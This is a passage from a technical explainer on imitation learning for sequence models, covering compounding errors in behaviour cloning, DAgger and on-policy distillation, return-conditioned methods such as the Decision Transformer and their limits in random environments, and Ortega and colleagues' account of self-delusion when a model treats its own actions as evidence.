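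LeCun's formula is compatible with this result if the error rate per step falls as runs get longer. If 1.5% of 100-step runs contain an error, and errors are spread evenly, the rate is about 0.015% per step. For the same share of 1,000-step runs to contain an error, the rate would have to be about 0.0015%. The rate could fall this way because a longer demonstration also contains more decisions to learn from.

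The guarantee requires that the set of policies not grow with the horizon. Transformers meet this condition in one respect, because they use the same weights at every position, whereas a system with a separate policy for each step does not. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range. If every step is worth one point, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does when each error loses the reward for one step.

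Randomness in the demonstrator makes learning slower. Cutting the loss to a tenth may then take 100 times as many demonstrations instead of ten times. If every step is worth a point, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon. This matters for language because different writers continue the same text differently.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by varying the horizon while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. In Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure learns to walk, the gap between clone and demonstrator stayed about the same from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, possibly because longer episodes contain more data. Their language task was to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. A small GPT-2-style transformer copied another with the same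 design, and here the gap grew with length.

They attribute the exception to the task, because longer bracket strings need a more complex policy and therefore a larger set of candidate policies. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the demonstrator network's weights, rose with length, which is indirect evidence for this explanation. In all these experiments the clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so it could in principle represent the demonstrator's policy, which is not guaranteed for a language model trained on human text.

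### When it cannot

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study misspecification, where no policy in the set available to the learner matches the demonstrator's. This happens when a model is too small for the distribution it has to learn, such as all the text on the internet, or when a policy sees only the present situation but the demonstrator used the whole history. The learner can then at best find the closest policy in the set. Even with unlimited data, next-token prediction may have a larger error than that policy, by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence.

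Suppose there are two candidate models for documents of 1,000 tokens. The first is perfect except after one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each recorded token half the probability it should. Its average extra loss per document is 0.0001 × 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07. The second is very slightly wrong at every token of every document, with an extra loss of 0.00006 per token, or 0.06 per document. Training therefore favors the second, even though the first is closer to the true distribution, with a squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.0002 compared with about 0.03 for the second. The horizon matters because the logarithmic loss penalizes the first model at all 1,000 tokens of a document that it had already got wrong.

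Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token, whatever the loss, can guarantee a factor much smaller than the horizon $H$. The proof uses a set of policies with separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer. The best policy in the set is at a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the target. For 100 steps that is about $10^{-30}$, which would still be undetectable after multiplying by 100. So the theorem does not show that this effect is noticeable in language models.

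The training data contain enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares candidate policies by the probabilities they give to whole trajectories and limits how much any one trajectory can count. Its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, however long the sequence is. But it has to find the policy that does best in its least favorable comparison with another candidate, using products of probabilities over all the steps, which is impractical for large networks.

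Rohatgi and colleagues examine a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of features. They show that a fast algorithm that limits error amplification to a nearly constant factor would also solve a puzzle that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The puzzle is to identify a secret selection of the bits in a string from repeated reports of whether their sum is odd or even, when some of the reports are wrong. If the puzzle is as hard as cryptographers think, the data contain the information needed to avoid error amplification, but no fast algorithm can extract it in every case.

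The result does not rule out a fast algorithm whose factor grows more slowly than the horizon, for example as its square root. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of $K$ tokens and reduces the factor from about $H$ to about $H/K$. Blocks of 10 would reduce a factor of 1,000 to 100, but the computing time rises steeply with $K$.

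All these results concern a demonstrator whose actions depend only on what the record contains. If a variable missing from the record also influenced the actions, the clone can make errors that more data of the same kind does not fix.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

The other approach is to let the policy practise in the situations that it creates. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

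1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy act, and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

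In the early rounds, the demonstrator can choose some of the actions, because a poor policy leads to situations that a better one would never encounter. If a learner driver did all the driving, for example, much of the early data would show the car off the road.

The possible loss is now about $uH\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the policy's own situations and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Over 100 steps with a 1% error rate, the possible loss is one step if $u$ is 1. If a single error can ruin the whole task, $u$ is 100 and the bound is as large as the old one. DAgger can teach a policy to recover from some errors, such as drifting off the road, but it can't help after an irreversible one, such as driving off a cliff. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger in a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator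 and in Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the demonstrator, and it outperformed earlier imitation methods in both.

Foster and colleagues find that when the network can represent the demonstrator and shares its weights across steps, no method that queries the demonstrator during training improves on ordinary cloning in every problem. Querying can still help a great deal in particular problems. They construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, and a wrong first action is simple to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction.

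A human could not label every token that a language model writes, but a stronger model can. This is on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the teacher calculates its own next-token probabilities after every prefix of that answer. Training then reduces the average difference between the two:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

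$D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. In this order, it weights each token by the student's probability, so the penalty is largest for tokens that have high probability under the student and low probability under the teacher. Suppose the student has written that 17 × 6 is 112. The teacher's own answers would rarely contain that line, so training on them would teach the student little about how to continue from it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher takes the wrong line as input and gives probabilities for what follows, which may include going back to check the calculation. Unlike in DAgger, the student receives a whole distribution instead of a single action, and it usually trains on newly generated answers instead of a growing dataset.

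The method is now a standard part of training language models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a response to the gap between fixed demonstrations and the histories a model encounters in use. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports replicating a result from Alibaba's Qwen team, in which the method matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost. The teacher provides a correction at every token, rather than a single reward at the end of an answer.

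Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026), in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combined the two signals. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on recorded answers, then let it write its own. They rewarded the correct answers and used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to guide each token. The average score on RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, rose from 64.5 to 74.8. On the longest inputs, which were 128,000 tokens, it rose from 11.0 to 44.5.

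These gains can't be credited to practising on the model's own text alone, because they are measured against the original model and so include the effect of the first stage of training. RULER also tests long inputs more than long outputs. When Ramos and colleagues skipped the first stage, however, the balance between long-input and short-input performance was worse. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also recommends starting with recorded answers when on-policy distillation fails, along with choosing prompts that suit the teacher.

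Li, Zuo and colleagues doubt whether the method will scale to very long tasks. One difficulty may be that the teacher has to evaluate each token with everything the student has written so far as context. If the teacher predicts less accurately when that context is full of mistakes, as the non-reasoning models did in the running-total experiment, its guidance will be least reliable where the student has made the most mistakes.

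## Does conditioning on a high return produce good actions?

A behaviour clone trained on a mixture of good and bad play reproduces the mixture. If a grandmaster played a third of the recorded chess games and a beginner played the rest, a perfect clone plays like a beginner in two games out of three. The clone can do better if the recordings include results. A developer labels each game with its result, trains the model to predict each move given the label, and supplies the label "win" at test time. This is an example of return conditioning, in which a developer trains a model to predict actions given the return that followed them, then gives it a high return as input. Training is still supervised prediction, and the model never has to act while it learns. Researchers call the problem of learning a policy from fixed recordings offline reinforcement learning.

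### The Decision Transformer

In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues wrote each recorded episode as one sequence:

$$\left(\hat R_t,\; s_t,\; a_t\right) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go. An episode with rewards of 0, 2 and 1 has returns-to-go of 3, 3 and 1. The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of rewards because the action should depend on future rewards, not past ones.

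The network is a GPT-style transformer that takes in the last $K$ steps, which was 30 for most of the Atari games. Each step fills three positions, one each for the return-to-go, the state and the action. Chen and colleagues call the contents of these positions tokens, but they are not entries in a fixed vocabulary. A learned layer converts each return, state or action directly into a vector, and a second vector marks the time step. At the position of each state, the network predicts the action. For discrete actions, such as button presses, the loss is

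$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log \pi\left(a_t \mid \hat R_{1:t},\, s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1}\right).$$

For continuous actions, such as joint torques, the training loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Without the returns, this training would be ordinary behaviour cloning. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting the states and returns, but this did not improve performance.

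During training, every return-to-go comes from the recording. At test time the episode hasn't happened yet, so the user has to supply the first one:

1. Choose a target return, such as an expert's score, and observe the first state.
2. Let the network choose an action.
3. Carry out the action and observe the reward and the new state.
4. Subtract the reward from the target.
5. Add the new target and state to the sequence, drop anything older than $K$ steps, and go back to step 2 until the episode ends.

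With a target of 90 and a first reward of 5, for example, the network chooses its second action given a target of 85.

### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues mainly compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading offline method at the time. Q-learning estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, which is the return an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The estimate satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

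$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is the expected reward $r$ plus the value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Computing values from those of later states is called dynamic programming. The "conservative" version makes the estimates pessimistic, because a policy that maximises estimated values also selects actions whose values are overestimated.

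On Atari games, each method learned from 500,000 steps, 1% of those recorded from an earlier learning agent. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a professional gamer's performance.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning all the data | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
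| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The Decision Transformer's scores are averages of three runs, and the Breakout runs varied widely, with a spread of 97.5 points. On Qbert, conditioning on a high return did not improve on plain behavior cloning.

The second test used D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots, on which an expert scores 100. Across nine datasets of running, hopping and walking, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. However, Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores from its original paper. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) lists the same 74.7 for the Decision Transformer on version 2 of the datasets, but 77.6 for CQL. On one hopping dataset, CQL scores 95.0 in this paper and 48.6 in Chen and colleagues' table. The two methods were therefore about equally good on these tasks.

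The last column of the table comes from a test of whether the Decision Transformer just imitates the best part of its data. Chen and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring recordings and cloned them. On eight robot datasets without expert data, cloning the best 10% averaged 56.7, compared with a reported 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. On Atari, where data were scarce, the same filter did far worse. A poor game of Breakout still contains information about how the ball moves, and return conditioning can use that information without copying the poor play. Another drawback of the filter is that finding the best percentage requires trying several in the environment.

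Return conditioning did best when the reward came late. In the Key-to-Door task, the agent passes through three rooms and gets a reward at the door in the last one only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. CQL has to pass the value of the key back through every step between them, while the return-to-go links the key to the reward directly. Cloning only the successful episodes worked about as well, at 95.1%.

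### Searching over predicted futures

Janner and colleagues published a different design, the Trajectory Transformer, in the same month. It predicts the whole trajectory, including states and rewards, and uses the predictions to plan. It represents each number by a token for the bin that number falls into, as Gato later did. For a robot with 11 numbers in its state and 3 in its action, each step would take 16 tokens, including one for the reward and one for the return-to-go.

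The planner adapts beam search, a method for finding likely sentences. It extends several candidate trajectories at once with steps to which the model assigns high probability. It then keeps those with the highest total of predicted rewards so far and predicted return-to-go. The agent takes the first action of the best candidate and plans again from the state it reaches. Because the model predicts actions as well as their consequences, the search mostly stays with actions similar to those in the data.

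The Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 on the nine D4RL datasets when its bins each held an equal share of the data. It could predict a simulated humanoid's movements for 100 steps without visible errors, but choosing an action could take several seconds, which is too slow to control most real machines. Users don't have to specify a target return, but the search selects predicted consequences along with actions, so it can still favour a plan that depends on luck.

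### What the request computes

With unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, we can calculate exactly what return conditioning produces. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the behaviour policy, meaning the mixture of policies that generated the recordings. In state $s$, the probability that a recording contains action $a$ followed by return $g$ is $\beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s,a)$. Dividing by the overall probability of $g$ in that state gives the probability of the action given the return:

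$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the conditioned policy is the recorded behaviour, reweighted by how often the requested return followed each action. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) starts its analysis from this result.

Suppose the recorded players of our text adventure waited in front of the door 50% of the time, opened it 30% of the time and took the key 20% of the time. They won 10% of games after waiting, 20% after opening the door and 80% after taking the key. The overall chance of winning was 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.27. If we condition on a win, the probability of taking the key rises from 0.20 to 0.16/0.27 ≈ 0.59. The probability of opening the door falls to 0.22, and the probability of waiting falls to 0.19.

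This is an improvement, but an agent that chose the action with the best chance of winning would take the key every time. The conditioned policy still waits in 19% of games because many of the recorded wins began with waiting. It can never choose an action that no recorded player took, since $\beta$ is zero for that action. The 80% also depends on how the recorded players continued, so the model chooses its first move as if those weaker players would make the remaining moves.

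How much this matters depends on why 20% of the games with the key ended in defeat. If the players made bad moves later, conditioning on a win at each later step avoids those moves. In a game without chance events, the conditioned policy would win every time, even after waiting, because it would follow a sequence of moves that led a player who waited to a win. But if the game includes a dice roll after the player takes the key, no later choice can change the result of that roll.

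### Three conditions for a guarantee

Brandfonbrener and colleagues turn this into a theorem for tasks of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It has three conditions:

- **Near-determinism.** For every state and action there is one usual reward and one usual next state, and the chance of anything else is at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may be random.
- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the recorded behaviour achieves the requested return with probability at least $\alpha$.
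- **Consistency.** The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer's loop.

The requested return, averaged over starting states, then exceeds the average return the agent actually gets by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

If the environment is deterministic, $\epsilon$ is zero and the agent gets the return the user asked for, so asking for the best achievable return gives an optimal policy. With a little randomness, the bound depends heavily on coverage. For 10 steps, $\epsilon$ = 0.001 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only 1% of the recordings achieve the requested return, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 10.

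Two one-step examples from the same paper, both with $\epsilon$ = 0.1, show how a little randomness can lead the policy to choose much worse actions. In one, the recorded agent chose equally often between a safe action that always returns 0.9 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If we ask for a return of 1, the safe action's weight is 0.5 × 0 = 0, because it never returns exactly 1, and the gamble's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing by the total gives the gamble a probability of 1, so the policy always chooses an action worth 0.1 on average over one worth 0.9. Asking for 0.9 would make the policy always choose the safe action, but the user would need to know to ask for that number.

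In the other example, no number works. A good action pays 1 with probability 0.9, and a bad one pays 1 with probability 0.1. Both pay 0 otherwise. The recorded agent was poor and chose the good action only 10% of the time. If we ask for a return of 1, the weights are

$$0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09 \quad\text{(good)}, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \quad\text{(bad)}.$$

The policy chooses each action half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. The only other return in the data is 0, and conditioning on it gives the good action a probability of about 1%. An expected reward of 0.5 is better than the recorded agent's average of 0.18 but far below the 0.9 from always choosing the good action. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. Q-learning finds the good action easily because it compares average rewards, which don't depend on how often the recorded agent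 chose each action.

Many early benchmarks did not reveal this weakness. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that Atari games and simulated robots are deterministic or nearly so, unlike driving a car or having a conversation. They built a small task in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. Return conditioning averaged −0.02 even with the best target return, while CQL scored 1, the best possible average.

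### When the requested return is rare

Even in a deterministic task, the method is practical only if the recordings contain the return we want. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which recording that return takes an enormous number of episodes. The first action leads to one of two places. In the better place, the right action earns 1 point, but the recorded agent chooses it only 10% of the time. In the worse place, the right action earns half a point, and the recorded agent chooses it 50% of the time. After a wrong action in either place, the agent earns no more points.

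Earning 5 points takes five right actions in a row in the better place, with a probability of about $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. In the worse place it takes ten, with a probability of about $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,000. A request for 5 points therefore makes the policy about 100 times as likely to choose the worse place as the better one. The policy chooses the better place only when the requested return is more than half the number of steps, which is out of reach in the worse place. In a task of 20 steps, the recorded agent earns that much about once in ten billion episodes. Dynamic programming can combine individual steps into a plan, so it needs only enough examples of each step.

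The same problem appears with neural networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks on a plane with a goal region in the middle, then trained policies on the same movements with different rewards. With a reward that rose gradually towards the goal, return conditioning did well. When they surrounded the goal with a ring that subtracted a point per step, almost no recorded walk had a positive return, and return-conditioned policies failed to achieve one.

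A user might try to get around poor coverage by requesting a higher return than any in the data. The Decision Transformer sometimes beat the best recorded score in the Atari game Seaquest this way. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested such requests on a simulated walking robot. When most of the recordings were poor, a simpler network called RvS, which takes in only the current state and the target, performed much worse once the target went well beyond the best recorded return, while the Decision Transformer stayed stable.

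Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer was stable because it could ignore the target return. The return has its own position in the sequence, so the attention mechanism can give it little weight. When they merged each return with the state at the same step, so that the model could not ignore it, performance fell quickly with unrealistic targets. A model that performs well with an unrealistic target may therefore just be ignoring it. Giving high-return recordings more weight in training, and adding a penalty to keep RvS close to recorded actions, raised average scores by 18% for RvS and 8% for the Decision Transformer.

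### Combining parts of different trajectories

Often no single recording is good from start to finish, but several contain good parts. Suppose some recorded drivers start in town A. Half of them go to a dead end, and the other half go to a junction and always turn the wrong way. Other drivers start in town B, go to the same junction and always turn towards the goal, which gives a reward of 1. The recordings can be combined into a route from A to the goal by following the first group to the junction and then turning as the second group does. Researchers call this stitching.

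Return conditioning can't do it here, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with an example of this form. No recording from A has a return of 1, so the model has no data for a requested return of 1 from A. If the requested return is 0, the driver goes to the junction half the time. The target is still 0 on arrival because the driver has not yet received a reward, so the driver turns the wrong way. Q-learning succeeds because it learns from B's drivers that the correct turn at the junction is worth 1, and therefore that driving from A to the junction is also worth 1.

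The transformer's memory can make stitching harder. Suppose we change the target to 1 at the junction. A model that takes only the current state as input now turns towards the goal. The Decision Transformer may not, because its input also shows that the driver came from A, and no recorded driver from A ever turned that way. The same memory helped on Atari, where cutting the context to a single step reduced the Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network identify which recorded policy it is continuing, but stitching requires switching from one recorded policy to another.

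Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional plane with a wall. Some recordings went from the start to an area, and others went from that area to the goal. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. RvS succeeded only because it followed the most common behaviour until it reached states from which recordings led to the goal. When they added distracting recordings that left the start in another direction, RvS failed too.

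AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching the end of a maze, also requires stitching. In a table by Janner and colleagues, the Decision Transformer scores 0 in four of five settings. But when Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, the Decision Transformer did better than the dynamic programming methods they tried. Those methods performed better with 5,000 expert demonstrations. The researchers also note that deep networks trained by dynamic programming are often unstable and hard to debug.

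### Removing luck from the request

Return conditioning fails in the coin-flip example because a return of 1 depends on both the agent's choice and its luck. Paster and colleagues prove that return conditioning can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on that goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Conditioning on winning a bet, for example, raises its probability of paying off to 1, so a better condition is the gambler's choice of bet, which doesn't change the odds.

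Their fix, ESPER, first trains a network to sort the trajectories into groups that are informative about the agent's actions but useless for predicting how the environment responds. It then calculates each group's average return and trains a policy conditioned on these averages instead of the actual returns. In the coin-flip example, the natural groups are the episodes with the good action, which average 0.9, and those with the bad action, which average 0.1. When conditioned on 0.9, the policy chooses the good action every time.

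ESPER scored the maximum of 1 on the gambling task. It scored 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, compared with 0.80 for ordinary return conditioning and 0.61 for CQL. It scored 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, compared with 0.57 for ordinary return conditioning and 0.70 for CQL.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object to conditioning on return because two very different behaviours can have the same average return, in which case the policy mixes them. They replace the return with a learned code for the future of the trajectory. Training penalises any information in the code about rewards or next states that the history and the current action don't already provide. At test time, the agent samples many codes, estimates the return for each with a learned value function, and acts on the one with the highest estimate. In one example, one action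 leads to a return of 100 with probability 0.01 and another always leads to a return of 10. Ordinary conditioning on 100 picks the first action, even though its average return is only 1, while their method compares the averages and picks the second.

Both methods remove the effect of luck from the label, but the label still describes a whole recorded trajectory. Neither method provides the missing connection between drivers from A and drivers from B.

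### Adding stitching

A learned value function can supply that connection. Janner and colleagues replaced the Trajectory Transformer's predicted return-to-go with a Q-function learned by dynamic programming. The combination averaged 84.0 on AntMaze, compared with 63.2 for the method that produced the Q-function and 11.8 for the Decision Transformer. But developers then have to train a value function, which return conditioning was meant to avoid.

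In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduce R²CSL, a method that can stitch with supervised learning alone. R²CSL drops the consistency condition. At every step, it conditions on the highest return-to-go that the data contain from the current state, instead of subtracting rewards from a fixed target. They prove that in a deterministic environment, the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy with a consistent target.

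In the two-town example, the best recorded return from A is 0, so the driver still has only a 50% chance of going to the junction. If the driver gets there, the target becomes 1 and the driver turns towards the goal, so the success rate rises from 0 to 50%.

Liu and colleagues get the rest by relabelling the recordings, replacing a step's return-to-go with its reward plus the best return-to-go known from the next state if that sum is higher. The trip from A to the junction now has a label of 1, so a request for 1 at A always selects it. In longer tasks, each pass over the data can carry the higher labels further back. After $H-1$ passes, the policy is the best that the recorded actions allow, again in a deterministic environment. The relabelling rule closely resembles the Bellman equation, so this guarantee comes from bringing return conditioning close to dynamic programming.

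In the experiments, the simple version helped only a little. Combined with the Decision Transformer, it raised the average on the nine D4RL robot datasets from 74.7 to about 76.5. On two medium-sized AntMaze tasks, it scored between 1 and 4 points, while the Decision Transformer alone scored 0. When Liu and colleagues added learned Q-values, the robot average rose to about 85 and the score on one of those mazes rose to about 50. QT, a 2024 transformer that also uses Q-values, scored about 90 on the robot datasets and 59 on the same maze.

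None of this solves the problem of luck. In the example with the safe 0.9 and the gamble, the highest recorded return is 1, so R²CSL would condition on a return of 1 and gamble every time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their method is meant to learn can be arbitrarily bad in a random environment, and they leave open how to solve this theoretically within return conditioning.

### The family in 2026

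Researchers are still developing the Decision Transformer. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) change how the target return enters the network, and *Decision Titan* (2026) adds a long-term memory that keeps learning at test time. The method's known theoretical limits have changed little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the need for near-deterministic environments and good coverage as a fundamental limitation that methods based on the Bellman equation do not share.

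Some recent work drops the return. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *DT-JEPA* that a return carries too little information about the future, because very different trajectories can earn the same total. It also ties the policy to one reward function. Their model instead predicts a compressed representation of the next several steps from the history and uses that prediction to guide the action, so it can train on recordings without rewards. For a new task, it then trains further in the environment while a learned value function steers it towards actions with higher estimated returns.

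Ni and colleagues report better results on D4RL than earlier Decision Transformer variants and other offline methods. They also prove a bound on how far the pre-trained policy can fall short of the one the same method would learn from unlimited data. The policy learned from unlimited data need not be good for any particular task. The improvement on a new task has to come from the value function and the practice.

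## What happens when a model treats its own actions as evidence?

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to show how a perfect predictor can go wrong once it starts to act. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on a long record of such games, which lists only the box the expert opened and what was inside. Half the entries read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize".

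The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of ½, and once the expert's choice arrives as input, it predicts a prize with certainty and is always right. When the model chooses instead, it picks box 1 at random, the harness adds "box 1" to the sequence, and the model again predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is ½, because the model picked the box without knowing its contents.

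Self-delusion is the error of treating one's own generated action as evidence about a hidden variable. Here, that variable is the prize's position, which influenced the expert's actions but does not appear in the record. A loss mask does not prevent the error, because the model's own action stays in its context.

### Conditioning and intervening

Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that someone opens and $o$ what is inside. If the expert opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

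$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1.$$

The 1 and the 0 are the expert's probabilities of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. These probabilities differ, so the expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is. But the model would have opened box 1 equally often wherever the prize was, so its own choice should leave the probability that the prize is in box 1 at ½.

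Causal theory writes do(a) for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside, so that its value gives no evidence about its usual causes. Once the box is open, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) \qquad\qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(o \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values for the two boxes must still be scaled to add up to 1. The left formula conditions on the action. The right formula treats the action as an intervention and differs only in omitting $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert takes action $a$ given $\theta$. Without that factor, the predicted chance of a prize in box 1 is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

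The contents of the box still count as evidence under the second formula. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the prize must be in box 2. The first formula gives both boxes a value of zero in this case, because the expert never found a frog. An agent can therefore learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system, and this may be why people can't tickle themselves.

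*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) counts an agent's action as an intervention only if the agent's control signal sets the variable independently of the variable's usual causes. Writing to a database can meet this condition, but rephrasing a prompt to the same language model does not, because the process under study also carries out the supposed intervention.

The right formula also depends on the causal order. Suppose a stagehand waits for the player to pick a box and then slips the prize into it. The record would be the same as in the original game, but now the model would be right to predict a prize with certainty.

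Standard reinforcement learning avoids the problem by leaving the agent out of its probability model. An action only selects the distribution of the next observation, which is equivalent to using the second formula. The problem arises when a single sequence model predicts both actions and observations.

### A five-armed bandit

The delusion is harmless in the two-box game, since either box wins half the time, but it does harm when later choices depend on the mistaken inference. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed bandit whose best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator has a correct model of all this but doesn't know which arm is best.

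Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best, so the odds that it is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. An imitator that treats its own pull as evidence multiplies the odds by both factors, 6 × ⅓ = 2, so it becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing.

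| Probability that the pulled arm is best | Before | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the pull | 20% | 33% | 82% |
| Treating the pull as an intervention | 20% | 8% | 43% |

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. In one of the runs where the agent treated its pulls as evidence, it pulled a wrong arm 19 times, although that arm gave a reward only five times. In another it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it settled on the best one. The agents that treated their pulls as interventions tried several arms, and each pulled the best one at least four times in the last five rounds.

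Three runs per method are only an illustration, and these look more uniform than expected from the stated probabilities. An agent that copies this expert should pull each arm with a probability of at most 0.6, so pulling the same arm 19 times out of 20 would be extremely rare. The calculation in the table doesn't depend on the runs.

The corrected rule is Thompson sampling, an established method for bandits. Before each round, the agent draws one hypothesis about the best arm from its current beliefs, acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true, and updates its beliefs on the reward alone. The probability that it pulls arm $a$ is then

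$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta),$$

with the current beliefs in place of $P(\theta)$. This is also the model's prediction of what the expert would do, so sampling from the corrected predictions amounts to Thompson sampling even if the network never represents a hypothesis explicitly. The agent tries an arm more often when that arm is more likely to be the best, and under broad conditions its policy converges to the expert's. Here that includes the expert's habit of pulling a worse arm 40% of the time.

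### Dialogue

In a conversation, the model's actions and observations are both text. Suppose the user writes the first word, the model writes the second, the user writes the third, and the model has to predict the fourth. Let $\theta$ stand for what the training text's writers knew or intended but did not write down. Ordinary prediction uses all three words as evidence about $\theta$. The correct prediction leaves out the second word's likelihood given $\theta$ when inferring $\theta$, because the model chose that word without knowing $\theta$.

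In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have often looked the name up. Once "Maxwell" is in the context, the model predicts the following text as if someone had looked it up, and may go on to add details about Maxwell's paper. Ortega and colleagues suggest that treating an action as evidence will change the model's predictions little when the rest of the conversation gives a lot of information about $\theta$, but can change them a lot when the conversation is ambiguous.

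### Training with an expert present

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that they call counterfactual teaching:

1. Draw a task at random and show the hidden variable to the expert, but not to the model.
2. Let the model predict the expert's action and sample its own action from that prediction.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been, and train the model to give it a higher probability.
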